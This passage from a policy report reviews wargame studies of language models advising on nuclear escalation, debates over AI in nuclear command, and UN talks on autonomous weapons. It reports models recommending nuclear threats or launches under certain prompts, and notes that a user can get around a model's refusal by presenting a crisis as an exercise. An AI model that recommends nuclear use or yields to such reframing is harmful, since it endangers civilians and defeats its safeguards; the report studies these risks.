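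Half of the scenarios are about escalation, and in these the model recommends one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of responses that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Picking at random would give 40%. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were for threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9% of responses, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

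The other scenarios cover arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not reliably show it in these scenarios. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model advised against building nuclear weapons in nearly all of its responses.

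All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. This is a demanding test, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it in all five runs only 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). But in most disagreements, the answers fell at different levels of escalation (none, conventional or nuclear). All five runs stayed at the same level on only 53% of escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42%.

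The models' recommendations depended heavily on which country they advised. In otherwise identical scenarios, the share of nuclear options, averaged across the models, was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. France ranked close to Russia, and China just below Britain, so the differences did not follow a simple divide between Western and other states.

Jensen and colleagues are right not to call this bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advice that ignored its doctrine would be poor advice. But the effect matters if planners use a model to play an adversary in an exercise. In these scenarios, a model playing North Korea would choose a nuclear option about three times as often as one playing the United States, and the planners could not tell how much of the difference came from real doctrine and how much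 from the way people write about North Korea.

Framing had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences that described a risk to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The rate of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate changed significantly.

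### The same question in Japanese

Most prompts in these experiments are in English. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese to see whether the language of the prompt affects their recommendations.

The model advises Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, on the last round of a contest for resources against Beta, which has none. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, launching wins immediately and Beta cannot retaliate. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing badly, level with Beta or already certain to win, and ran each combination 30 times.

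When Alpha had already won, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, its launch rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese, but when Alpha was losing, it fell only from 97% to 90%. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese runs when Alpha had already won. Japanese did not make every model more cautious. GPT-5.2 and three others launched in at least 83% of runs in every scenario and language. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash launched less consistently but was no more restrained in Japanese.

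The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. In a follow-up test, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and instructions to reason in English, it launched in 80% of runs.

Touchent connects the effect to the way Japanese encodes the experience of atomic bombing. For example, the language has a single prefix for things the bomb irradiated, used in everyday words for survivors, pianos and streetcars. When the model reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs and civilian lives that the prompt hadn't mentioned. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Claude Sonnet also never launched in French when Alpha had already won, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 100% of those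 runs in French, up from 53% in English. Small differences in wording may also have contributed, since Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, but they cannot explain the follow-up result, in which the English prompt stayed the same.

In the main English test, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of the already-won runs. Adding an instruction to think and write its analysis in English, the language it was already using, raised that to 93%. Touchent treats this as a side effect, but it may be the most useful finding for anyone building an adviser, because an engineer could easily add such an instruction without expecting it to affect the advice.

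### Reducing escalation

If small changes can make a model more aggressive, other small changes should be able to make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested two such methods that need no technical expertise, using a version of Rivera's wargame and the small model Mistral-7B. They ran each variation ten times and scored every action on a scale from −2 (for steps such as opening peace talks) to 60 (for nuclear escalation).

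Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced the average escalation score from 6.37 at a temperature of 1 to 3.96 at 0.5 and 3.33 at 0.01. Adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words also reduced the score. A summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8%. Asking the model to write privately about balancing its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions lowered it by 28%, and asking it to write about de-escalation lowered it by 57%, to 2.76. Nuclear actions were already rare, with roughly six across all ten baseline runs, and the de-escalation prompt eliminated them.

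A simplified formula shows why temperature has this effect. If a model chooses between options in a single draw, the chance of each option at temperature *T* changes like this:

new chance ∝ (chance at temperature 1)^(1/*T*)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model chooses a nuclear strike 5% of the time and restraint 95% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the chance of a strike to about 0.3%. But if the model chose the strike 60% of the time, the same change would raise the chance to 69%, and a temperature near zero would make a strike almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes rare answers rarer, so it helps only if the dangerous answer is the rare one. It would probably also make the benchmark's repeated runs agree more often, since Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, but greater agreement would not make the advice better.

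Elbaum and Panter's experiment doesn't support their broad conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one model, and they acknowledge that the game cannot measure whether a nation achieved its objectives, so a model that always recommended negotiating would score very well. They did show that a short instruction can make a model escalate less, but Touchent's prompt, which told models to win, shows that instructions can also make models escalate more. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has a lot of influence over the advice.

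### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, so its results show how much depends on the design.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Leader of an invented state | Adviser to a real state | Adviser to an invented state |
| Decisions | Up to 40 turns against another model | One | One, after nine fixed rounds |
| Aim | Gain more territory | None given | Win |
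| Enemy can retaliate | Yes | Depends on the scenario | No |
| Options | 30, of which 10 are nuclear | 5, of which 2 are nuclear | 11, of which 2 are nuclear |
| GPT-5.2's result | Reached the level of tactical use in 9 of 14 appearances | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of responses | Launched in 100% of runs in English |

Part of the gap arises because Payne's 95% is a share of games, whereas the benchmark's percentages are shares of single responses. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47).

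Payne's appendix allows a closer comparison. His models made about 616 choices, excluding final turns, and 28 of these (4.5%) were at the tactical level or higher. Even if every final-turn choice had also been that high, the share would be only 11%. Another 240 were at the lower nuclear levels, such as signalling and threats, which brings the nuclear share to 44%. That is still about twice the rate of the most escalatory model in the benchmark, so differences in counting explain much of the gap but not all of it.

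Rewards probably explain much of the remaining difference. Payne's scoring gives territory to the more aggressive side, and Touchent's rules give immediate victory for a launch, while the benchmark offers nothing to win. Repeated play also contributes, because each side responds to an opponent that is also escalating. By turn 12, a model may face a much worse crisis than a scenario writer would put in a single question.

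The role of adviser does not by itself make a model cautious. Touchent's models were advisers, and most of them launched almost every time. The difference in roles between Payne's study and the benchmark may therefore matter less than it seems. Payne's models played leaders with personalities, one of whom cared about prestige and his personal legacy, while the benchmark's models played advisers.

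The range of options also matters. The benchmark has a single option for nuclear use, so a model cannot choose a tactical strike separately from a strategic one, even though some prompts mention a tactical strike. Payne's ladder includes a tactical strike on a military target, which a model can describe as limited, and puts several small steps between conventional war and that strike. The ladder is more realistic in this respect, because a real staff would also prepare limited options. None of these experiments varied one feature at a time, so they do not show how much each feature contributed to the results.

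### From a simulation to a real adviser

The percentages are not forecasts of what a military system would recommend, because that system would have its own instructions, classified documents and software tools. Jensen and colleagues say that any such system needs its own evaluation because it may behave differently from the base model. Staff would also be more likely to ask for several options with their risks than for a single choice.

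Multiple-choice questions can keep models from giving reasonable advice that isn't among the options. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of prompts with a "None of the above" option, models chose it in 19% of escalation responses and in 14 of 24 responses on arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original options did not allow. Most of the 40 alternatives resembled a listed option with conditions attached, and only one included a nuclear element.

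A model may also behave differently when it treats the question as a game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic simulation because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Those refusals might be more relevant to a real crisis than the answers given in the simulation. But a military customer would probably want a version that answers, and a user can get around a refusal by describing the crisis as an exercise.

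These experiments also can't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, because none of the three had human players face the same choices. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in the Cuban missile crisis, but he points out that the historical record is short and contains only the crises that people survived.

The models' sensitivity is more likely to carry over to real systems than any particular rate measured in these tests. Their advice changed with the deadline, the country, the language of the reasoning and a sentence in the instructions, and it sometimes varied between identical runs. A staff officer who uses an adviser in a crisis has to specify several of these things and may not realise that they affect the answer. Deadlines are especially hard to leave out, because anyone asking for advice during a missile warning would naturally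 say how many minutes are left. GPT-5.2's results suggest that a model that looked restrained in tests without time pressure might not stay that way. An officer could also repeat the question until the model gave the answer a superior wanted. Running the same question many times and reporting all the answers would expose some of this instability, though it would not show which answer was right.

The results are also tied to particular model versions. Every model in the 2026 experiments was available by early March of that year, and developers have since released more capable ones, which are not necessarily more restrained. Claude Opus 4.6, the largest of the three Claude models that Touchent tested, never launched in English when Alpha was level or winning, but launched in 90% of runs when Alpha was losing. The smallest, Haiku 4.5, launched in 10% of the losing runs.

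## Could AI advice make nuclear decisions safer?

An AI adviser is worth having if it leaves a leader better off than the present arrangements do, even if it is sometimes wrong. Ford (2026), a former senior arms control official at the US State Department, makes this comparison the main test of AI advice in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*. In a missile warning, a president now has a few minutes, a short briefing and a small set of prepared plans. Ford points out that the president might want to spare some targets and add others, and that staff could hardly work out such a plan in the time available. Software might estimate the plan's military effect and the civilian harm. The decision might still be worse than one made over days with many human advisers, but the president would not have that time or help in a warning crisis.

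### The case for an AI adviser

In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) on whether the United States should rely more on AI in NC3, defence and space specialist Sarah Mineiro argued that AI could save time. She estimated that 25 to 30 minutes are available after an intercontinental missile launch, and said software should sort sensor data and calculate flight paths so that people could spend more of those minutes on the consequences of a response. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, also thought that faster analysis of satellite and radar signals would give leaders longer to decide, provided it was no less accurate. They judged AI decision support relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, though they were writing before ChatGPT was released.

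In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay expects the main benefit to come from examining more scenarios. Human staffs examine a handful, and he thinks AI analysts could examine millions. He imagines a group of specialised models in which one maps the ways a conflict could escalate, another estimates what the adversary believes, and another looks for ways to end the fighting. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, wants a model to estimate how an adversary would react to each American option. Commanders would treat the estimate as a "single input".

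### Where the saved minutes go

The missile's flight time sets the deadline in a missile warning, and a rival can't shorten it by buying faster software. Any minutes that software saves should therefore go to the president. The rough timeline at the start of this report left 13 minutes for everything before the president's decision. Software couldn't save all of them, because radar can't detect a missile until it comes into view, but if it saved three, the president would have 13 minutes to decide instead of 10. Hruby and Miller add that ground radars detect hypersonic weapons later in flight, which could cancel the gain.

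How the software saves time also matters. According to Hruby and Miller, the head of US Northern Command told Congress in 2020 that people should supervise nuclear missile detection rather than approve its results, because machines are faster. This change would save time by weakening the kind of check that Petrov provided in 1983.

In a slower crisis, the deadline depends on what the other side does. Ford describes how armed forces try to observe, decide and act faster than their opponents. If both sides install faster software, each may end up with no more time to think than before. Ford worries more about this competition speeding up conventional war between nuclear powers than about AI inside nuclear command.

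Paul Scharre, who opposed Mineiro in the CSIS debate, welcomed the aim of buying time but doubted that a prediction would achieve it. A president who receives an early warning from an algorithm also has to decide whether to believe it, which takes time.

Governments can gain far more time to decide by changing their nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) notes that a state without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning. He doesn't say whether any state should give up these missiles, but the example shows that decision time is short partly because of the forces governments choose to keep.

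### Fewer false alarms

Better sensing is probably the most solid of the claimed benefits. In the earlier example of rare attacks, a warning system produced 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If AI cut the false alarm rate to a tenth without missing more attacks, leaders and officers would face about 9,000 fewer false alarms. But a single alarm would still have only a 9% chance of being real (99 out of about 1,099), so a leader would still need independent confirmation.

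Lin thinks an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one. A realistic exercise contains everything sensors would report in a real attack, so someone has to look beyond the data. But this depends on where the AI gets its data. The real sensors had detected nothing in 1979, and an AI that read them directly could have contradicted the screens, much as the officers did.

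Simple software could prevent some human errors. Scharre recalled in the CSIS debate that in 2007 the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone noticing they were missing. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University suggested that an automatic reminder to check for nuclear weapons before take-off would have been useful, and Scharre agreed that such checks could help.

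### Predicting a war or mapping it

Peters gives an invented example of the advice he wants, in which the United States considers destroying a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68% chance of a conventional Chinese attack on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, and a 12% chance of a nuclear strike (10% on Guam and 2% on Hawaii).

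It would be very hard to check whether 12% was right. Suppose a second model put the risk at 30%, and China did not respond with nuclear weapons. The first model had given that outcome an 88% chance and the second 70%, so the result would favour the first only slightly. Even if the first model was exactly right, it would take roughly 30 such strikes, each an independent test, for the results to favour it by 20 to 1. Scharre made a related point about self-driving cars, which improved by driving on real roads and having accidents, a way of learning that isn't available for nuclear command.

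This problem affects some kinds of advice more than others. Hruby and Miller note that engineers have data on missile launches and can add simulations based on the physics of rocket engines. Engineers have much less data on failures of warning systems. Lin considers AI better suited to optimisation, where people can measure the result, than to recommending courses of action. Lin also calls judgements of an adversary's intent inherently risky.

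Keay avoids some of the difficulty by arguing that a model should show which paths a crisis could take, rather than predict which one it will take. If it finds a way to end a war that staff had overlooked, diplomats can judge the idea on its merits without knowing how often the model is right. This argument is better than Peters's because it needs only a proposal that people can check. A little evidence supports it. When the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark let models reject the listed answers on arms control, some proposed conditional cooperation, which was not among them. But the models in Payne's tournament never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, so a wide search can still miss peaceful options if the instructions make them look like defeat.

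Keay ran a language model hundreds of times through scenarios that included a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a war involving the United States, China and Russia in 2035. The first nuclear use tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, not when the state was collapsing. It was usually limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay's own results are claims about what is likely, not just a map of what could happen, so they need the same validation as a prediction.

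Keay reports that human exercises and his own analysis also pointed to nuclear use at this stage. However, he had given the model military doctrine, historical cases and insights from wargames, so some of the agreement may come from that material. He also told the model to weigh escalation against restraint, and Elbaum and Panter found that a similar instruction reduced escalation by itself. Keay is right that nuclear theory rests on very few real crises. More simulations can expose weak assumptions, but they don't add real crises to the record.

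### Challenging the group

A small group of advisers under pressure may settle on one interpretation of a crisis and stop raising doubts. A language model could argue the opposite case at any hour without risking a career. Keay attributes the greatest strategic catastrophes more to overconfidence in simple ideas of how a war will unfold than to irrationality, and he expects simulations to make such assumptions easier to see.

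A model may not challenge a group's assumptions, because the group usually writes the question. If an aide asks how to respond to "the coming attack", the model may accept that an attack is coming. A group that dislikes objections can also choose not to ask for them, or dismiss the model's objections more easily than a colleague's. A dissenting model could plausibly make decisions safer, but this is largely untested. Researchers could test it by giving teams of officers a crisis briefing that contains a false assumption, and comparing teams that have a dissenting model with teams that have a human dissenter or no dissenter.

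### How restrained are people?

Surveys of the general public cast doubt on the assumption, common in arguments against AI advice, that people are more reluctant than machines to use nuclear weapons. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran that recreated the choice the United States faced in 1945. A majority prioritized protecting American troops and achieving U.S. war aims, even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians with nuclear weapons. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use (quoted in Stanford FSI, *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*).

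Such attitudes can also shift with the arguments people hear. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a 2025 study that paired messages for and against nuclear use. A message's effect depended partly on whether it told people something they hadn't already considered. But Smetana and Onderco, in *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, found that Russian public support for using nuclear weapons stayed stable after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, despite aggressive official nuclear rhetoric.

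Leaders and officials may be more cautious than the public about using nuclear weapons. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, found substantial differences between the two groups. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, explains such gaps partly by how little the public knows about nuclear weapons and how rarely people think about them. He suggests that whether nuclear weapons continue to go unused may therefore depend on elite restraint.

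But elites also respond to the public. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed British parliamentarians and officials from the United States and Britain. High public support for a strike made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a state that had none. Public opinion had less effect on their support for retaliation.

These surveys undermine the idea that people are restrained simply because they are human, but they don't show that language models are safer. The survey respondents and the models in the wargames answered different questions, and the respondents didn't have to face the consequences of their choices. A fair test would also compare leaders with and without an AI adviser, because a human decides in both cases, but none of these studies does that.

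### The case for keeping language models out

In the CSIS debate, Scharre and Mineiro agreed that nuclear weapons must always be available when the president orders their use and must never be used otherwise. Scharre argued that AI is far too unreliable to meet this standard, even if being right 80% or 90% of the time is good enough in other fields. His most serious point was that peacetime success could make the danger worse. Officers might come to trust a system that had worked for years, and it could then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

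Scharre also used Petrov as an example of human judgement, and thought an AI in his place would just have done what it was trained to do. That argument is weaker now, because Petrov's reasoning is famous and a current language model could easily repeat it. But it is much less clear that the model would identify the equivalent clue in a crisis nobody has written about.

Lin supports some uses of AI, but his criteria make a stronger case against language models in particular. Lin considers an application less risky if it meets one or more of these conditions:

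- mistakes have minor consequences
- businesses already do something similar
- people have time to review the output
- the output can be compared with a clear truth
- the rest of the system works without it
- other safeguards can limit the worst failure

Using a language model to tell a president what an adversary intends during a missile warning fails at least three of these conditions, because the stakes are extremely high, there is almost no time for review, and nobody can check the answer. Narrower software that engineers can test could calculate flight paths and estimate damage, and staff could use a language model to search for ways out of a crisis long before one began. The language model's remaining task during the warning would be judging the adversary's intentions, the task for which there is the least evidence that it works.

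Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't solve this because, as Scharre pointed out, the explanation may not give the real reason for the answer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that a system trusted with nuclear decisions would have to resist inputs manipulated by an adversary, which has proved very difficult.

Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't solve the problem either, because in a fully automated warning chain like the one Lin imagines, that person would know only what the system reported. The case for excluding AI is therefore strong when a leader has minutes to decide, but weaker when a crisis lasts for weeks and staff can check the model's claims against the original reports.

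Even Ford accepts part of this case. He thinks deterrence and escalation control depend on leaders' fears, ambitions and values, and doubts that even very good AI could manage them. He argues for AI advice in a warning crisis mainly because it could work out the president's options quickly, which doesn't require understanding the opponent.

### Threats that carry themselves out

A state might also want AI in its nuclear forces to frighten an opponent. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a preprint later published in a journal as *Delegating Destruction* (2026), tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. Threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are usually hard to make credible, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. A leader who hands the launch to a computer gives up some of the ability to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this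 to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

Participants read about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, he keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically when it detects a NATO attack. Members of the public read one version, while members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table shows how the automated threat compared with the ordinary one.

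| | 800 British citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 British citizens, 2024 | 117 British MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference, at about 39% for both |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

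The MPs were more willing to give way to the automated threat even though they didn't find it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to justify to the public. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they call the effects "meaningful but modest" and urge NATO countries not to automate launches. They point out that a real government would have to convince its opponent that the system existed, and would have a reason to bluff. In the experiment, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat.

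These findings concern systems that can launch weapons themselves. An automated threat works by removing the leader's choice, but an adviser leaves the leader to decide. If anything, an adviser that finds more options gives the leader more ways to back down. The findings could still matter for advice if a rival suspects that an advisory system can also launch weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz think an opponent may give way without being certain that the launch is automated, so a state might benefit from leaving its AI's role unclear.

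### Where supporters and critics agree

Both speakers in the CSIS debate supported using machines for the tasks machines do best. Scharre accepted AI for designing computer chips, landing aircraft and identifying mobile missile launchers in images. Mineiro wanted to use it mostly in the early stages, such as planning and identification, and thought it became less appropriate closer to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Lin adds predictive maintenance and continuous screening of people with access to nuclear weapons, with humans reviewing any concerns the software flags.

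Training and exercises are also fairly uncontroversial, because a mistake there would teach a bad lesson rather than start a war. Peacetime planning is more disputed. Lin thinks using AI to select targets is safer in advance than during a war, because people have time to check its suggestions. But participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop put planning among the riskier uses. An error that staff miss in peacetime could still be in the plan when a president needs it.

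The two sides disagree over whether software should go beyond describing what an adversary has done and give a leader predictions of what it will do during a crisis. Scharre would let AI identify a missile launcher but called a system for predicting a surprise attack "a terrible application". Peters would consult a model in the most acute crises, and argues that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Scharre objects that nobody has the data to find out whether AI can predict those reactions better.

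## Why have rule-makers concentrated on battlefield weapons?

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but for most of that time they said little about AI that advises leaders. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that governments historically saw military AI "through the lens of autonomous weapon systems" and have looked at it more broadly since 2023. The best-supported explanation is that states took up the subject in a forum that can regulate only conventional weapons, and that their work there influenced what they discussed elsewhere.

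### The campaign and the Geneva talks

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began its campaign in 2013. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

In 2014 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. The 1980 convention restricts conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a new protocol could cover autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then created a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work.

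Bruun and colleagues report that the group has agreed that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. More and more states also support prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with that law and restricting all others, though they still disagree about which weapons belong in each category.

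The group has also spent a lot of time on definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted to delete it, partly because it could exclude weapons that only injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, and warned that leaving out "identify" could bring in guided missiles. Most other states thought this was too narrow. Bruun and colleagues see these as disputes about how many weapons a future agreement would cover. Strategic AI falls outside every version because it gives advice and doesn't engage targets.

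The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. At their 2021 Review Conference, a majority wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigns for such rules, held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking this. All four have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed having them.

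### The General Assembly

Supporters of new rules could avoid the consensus requirement by turning to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, though its resolutions don't bind states. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for negotiations on a binding treaty. Spoljaric (2025), in *Preserving human control over the use of force*, recalls that the appeal aimed to keep humans in control of force.

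A few weeks later the Assembly's First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The campaign's report, Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), counted 164 states in favour, compared with the convention's 126 members at the time.

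That same month, the convention's members gave their experts until 2026 to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Stop Killer Robots suspected that some states wanted a long mandate to keep the work from moving to the Assembly. That is an opponent's view of their motives, but the mandate had a similar effect. Bruun and colleagues find that it made states cautious in other forums while they waited for the experts to finish.

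Support in the Assembly has stayed high, but the United States has changed sides.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

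The 2024 result comes from a United Nations press release, and the 2025 totals come from the official record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Bruun and colleagues think the American and Israeli shift in 2025 probably reflects the change of US administration and rising international tension, among other things. China abstained that year.

### What happened in 2026

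The Geneva experts adopted their elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Shortly before, the ICRC (2026) had said the draft captured many areas of agreement but that a binding treaty would need several critical additions.

The October resolution called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 in favour and five against, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), says this was the vote in the First Committee.

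The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that the United States did support further work by consensus towards a non-binding instrument, while Russia's foreign ministry called restrictions premature. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

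The talks ended on 21 November. Members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years but did not commit to making it binding, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The experts can now write an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Supporters of a treaty did not get a mandate to negotiate one, though the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a treaty was still possible.

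The new mandate goes a little further than the previous one, because the experts will now draft an instrument and not just its elements. But the consensus rule still applies, so any of the 128 members can block the result in 2028. The mandate also still covers only weapons, not AI that advises on war.

### The forum and the law

Most explanations for the focus on weapons are inferences, because diplomats seldom record why they left a subject off an agenda. The exception is the forum's limits, which are in writing. A United Nations (2025) conference document ties the experts' work to the "objectives and purpose" of the convention and to technology "in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Strategic AI falls outside both limits, because the convention covers conventional weapons rather than nuclear ones, and a system that only gives advice is not a weapon. The experts could not have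 taken it up without a new mandate, which any member could have blocked.

The choice of Geneva as a forum doesn't explain why states failed to raise strategic AI elsewhere. In May 2025, 96 states attended two days of consultations on autonomous weapons in New York under the General Assembly, a wider forum. They discussed matters that the Geneva talks largely leave aside, such as police use of these weapons and the risk of armed groups obtaining them, but they kept to the subject of weapons.

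Part of the reason may be that governments were better prepared to discuss autonomous weapons. When the Secretary-General asked for views on them in 2024, 73 states replied. When he asked about other kinds of military AI for his 2025 report, only 31 did. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have more capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. This difference could be a result of the focus on autonomous weapons as much as a cause, because foreign ministries that have sent people to Geneva for ten years to discuss these weapons will have developed positions on them.

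Humanitarian law gave the campaign a ready argument. The ICRC can argue that an unpredictable weapon makes it hard to obey rules that states have already accepted, particularly those that protect civilians. The ICRC is also a permanent advocate on the subject, with long experience of weapons treaties. It is concerned with how states fight, whatever their reasons for going to war, so advice on whether to start a war has no comparable advocate. This last point is an inference, but it is consistent with the talks, where humanitarian law has come up in almost every argument between the experts.

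The legal explanation works less well for nuclear advice. The International Court of Justice applied humanitarian law to nuclear weapons in 1996, so a lawyer could ask whether a leader who relied on an opaque recommendation had taken feasible precautions. But nobody had occasion to raise that question in the weapons talks.

### Victims and secrecy

A machine that kills someone is easier to campaign against than a misleading paragraph in a briefing. Guterres called autonomous weapons "merciless" in his message to the November conference, and reports on the talks mentioned Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Nobody can point to a death caused by a language model misinforming a head of government, and if one has happened, the evidence is probably classified.

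This explanation is plausible, but visible victims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a campaign to focus on a technology. EconoTimes notes that the Associated Press compared autonomous weapons with blinding lasers, which governments restricted in 1995 while the technology was still emerging. The people on Lavender's target lists are visible victims of advisory software, yet the weapons talks did not extend to such software. Nuclear weapons have had well-known victims since 1945, but there is no known case in which advice from strategic AI caused harm.

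Secrecy makes such a case less likely to emerge and makes rules harder to write. A diplomat who doesn't know whether a rival uses a language model for early warning can hardly propose detailed limits on that use.

But secrecy surrounds autonomous weapons too. Anews points out that public information doesn't always show how much humans were involved in a particular attack. Rule-makers still discuss these weapons, and states can agree on a principle without inspecting anyone's software. For strategic AI, secrecy therefore better explains the lack of detailed rules, which someone would have to verify, than the lack of discussion.

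### Resistance from nuclear-armed states

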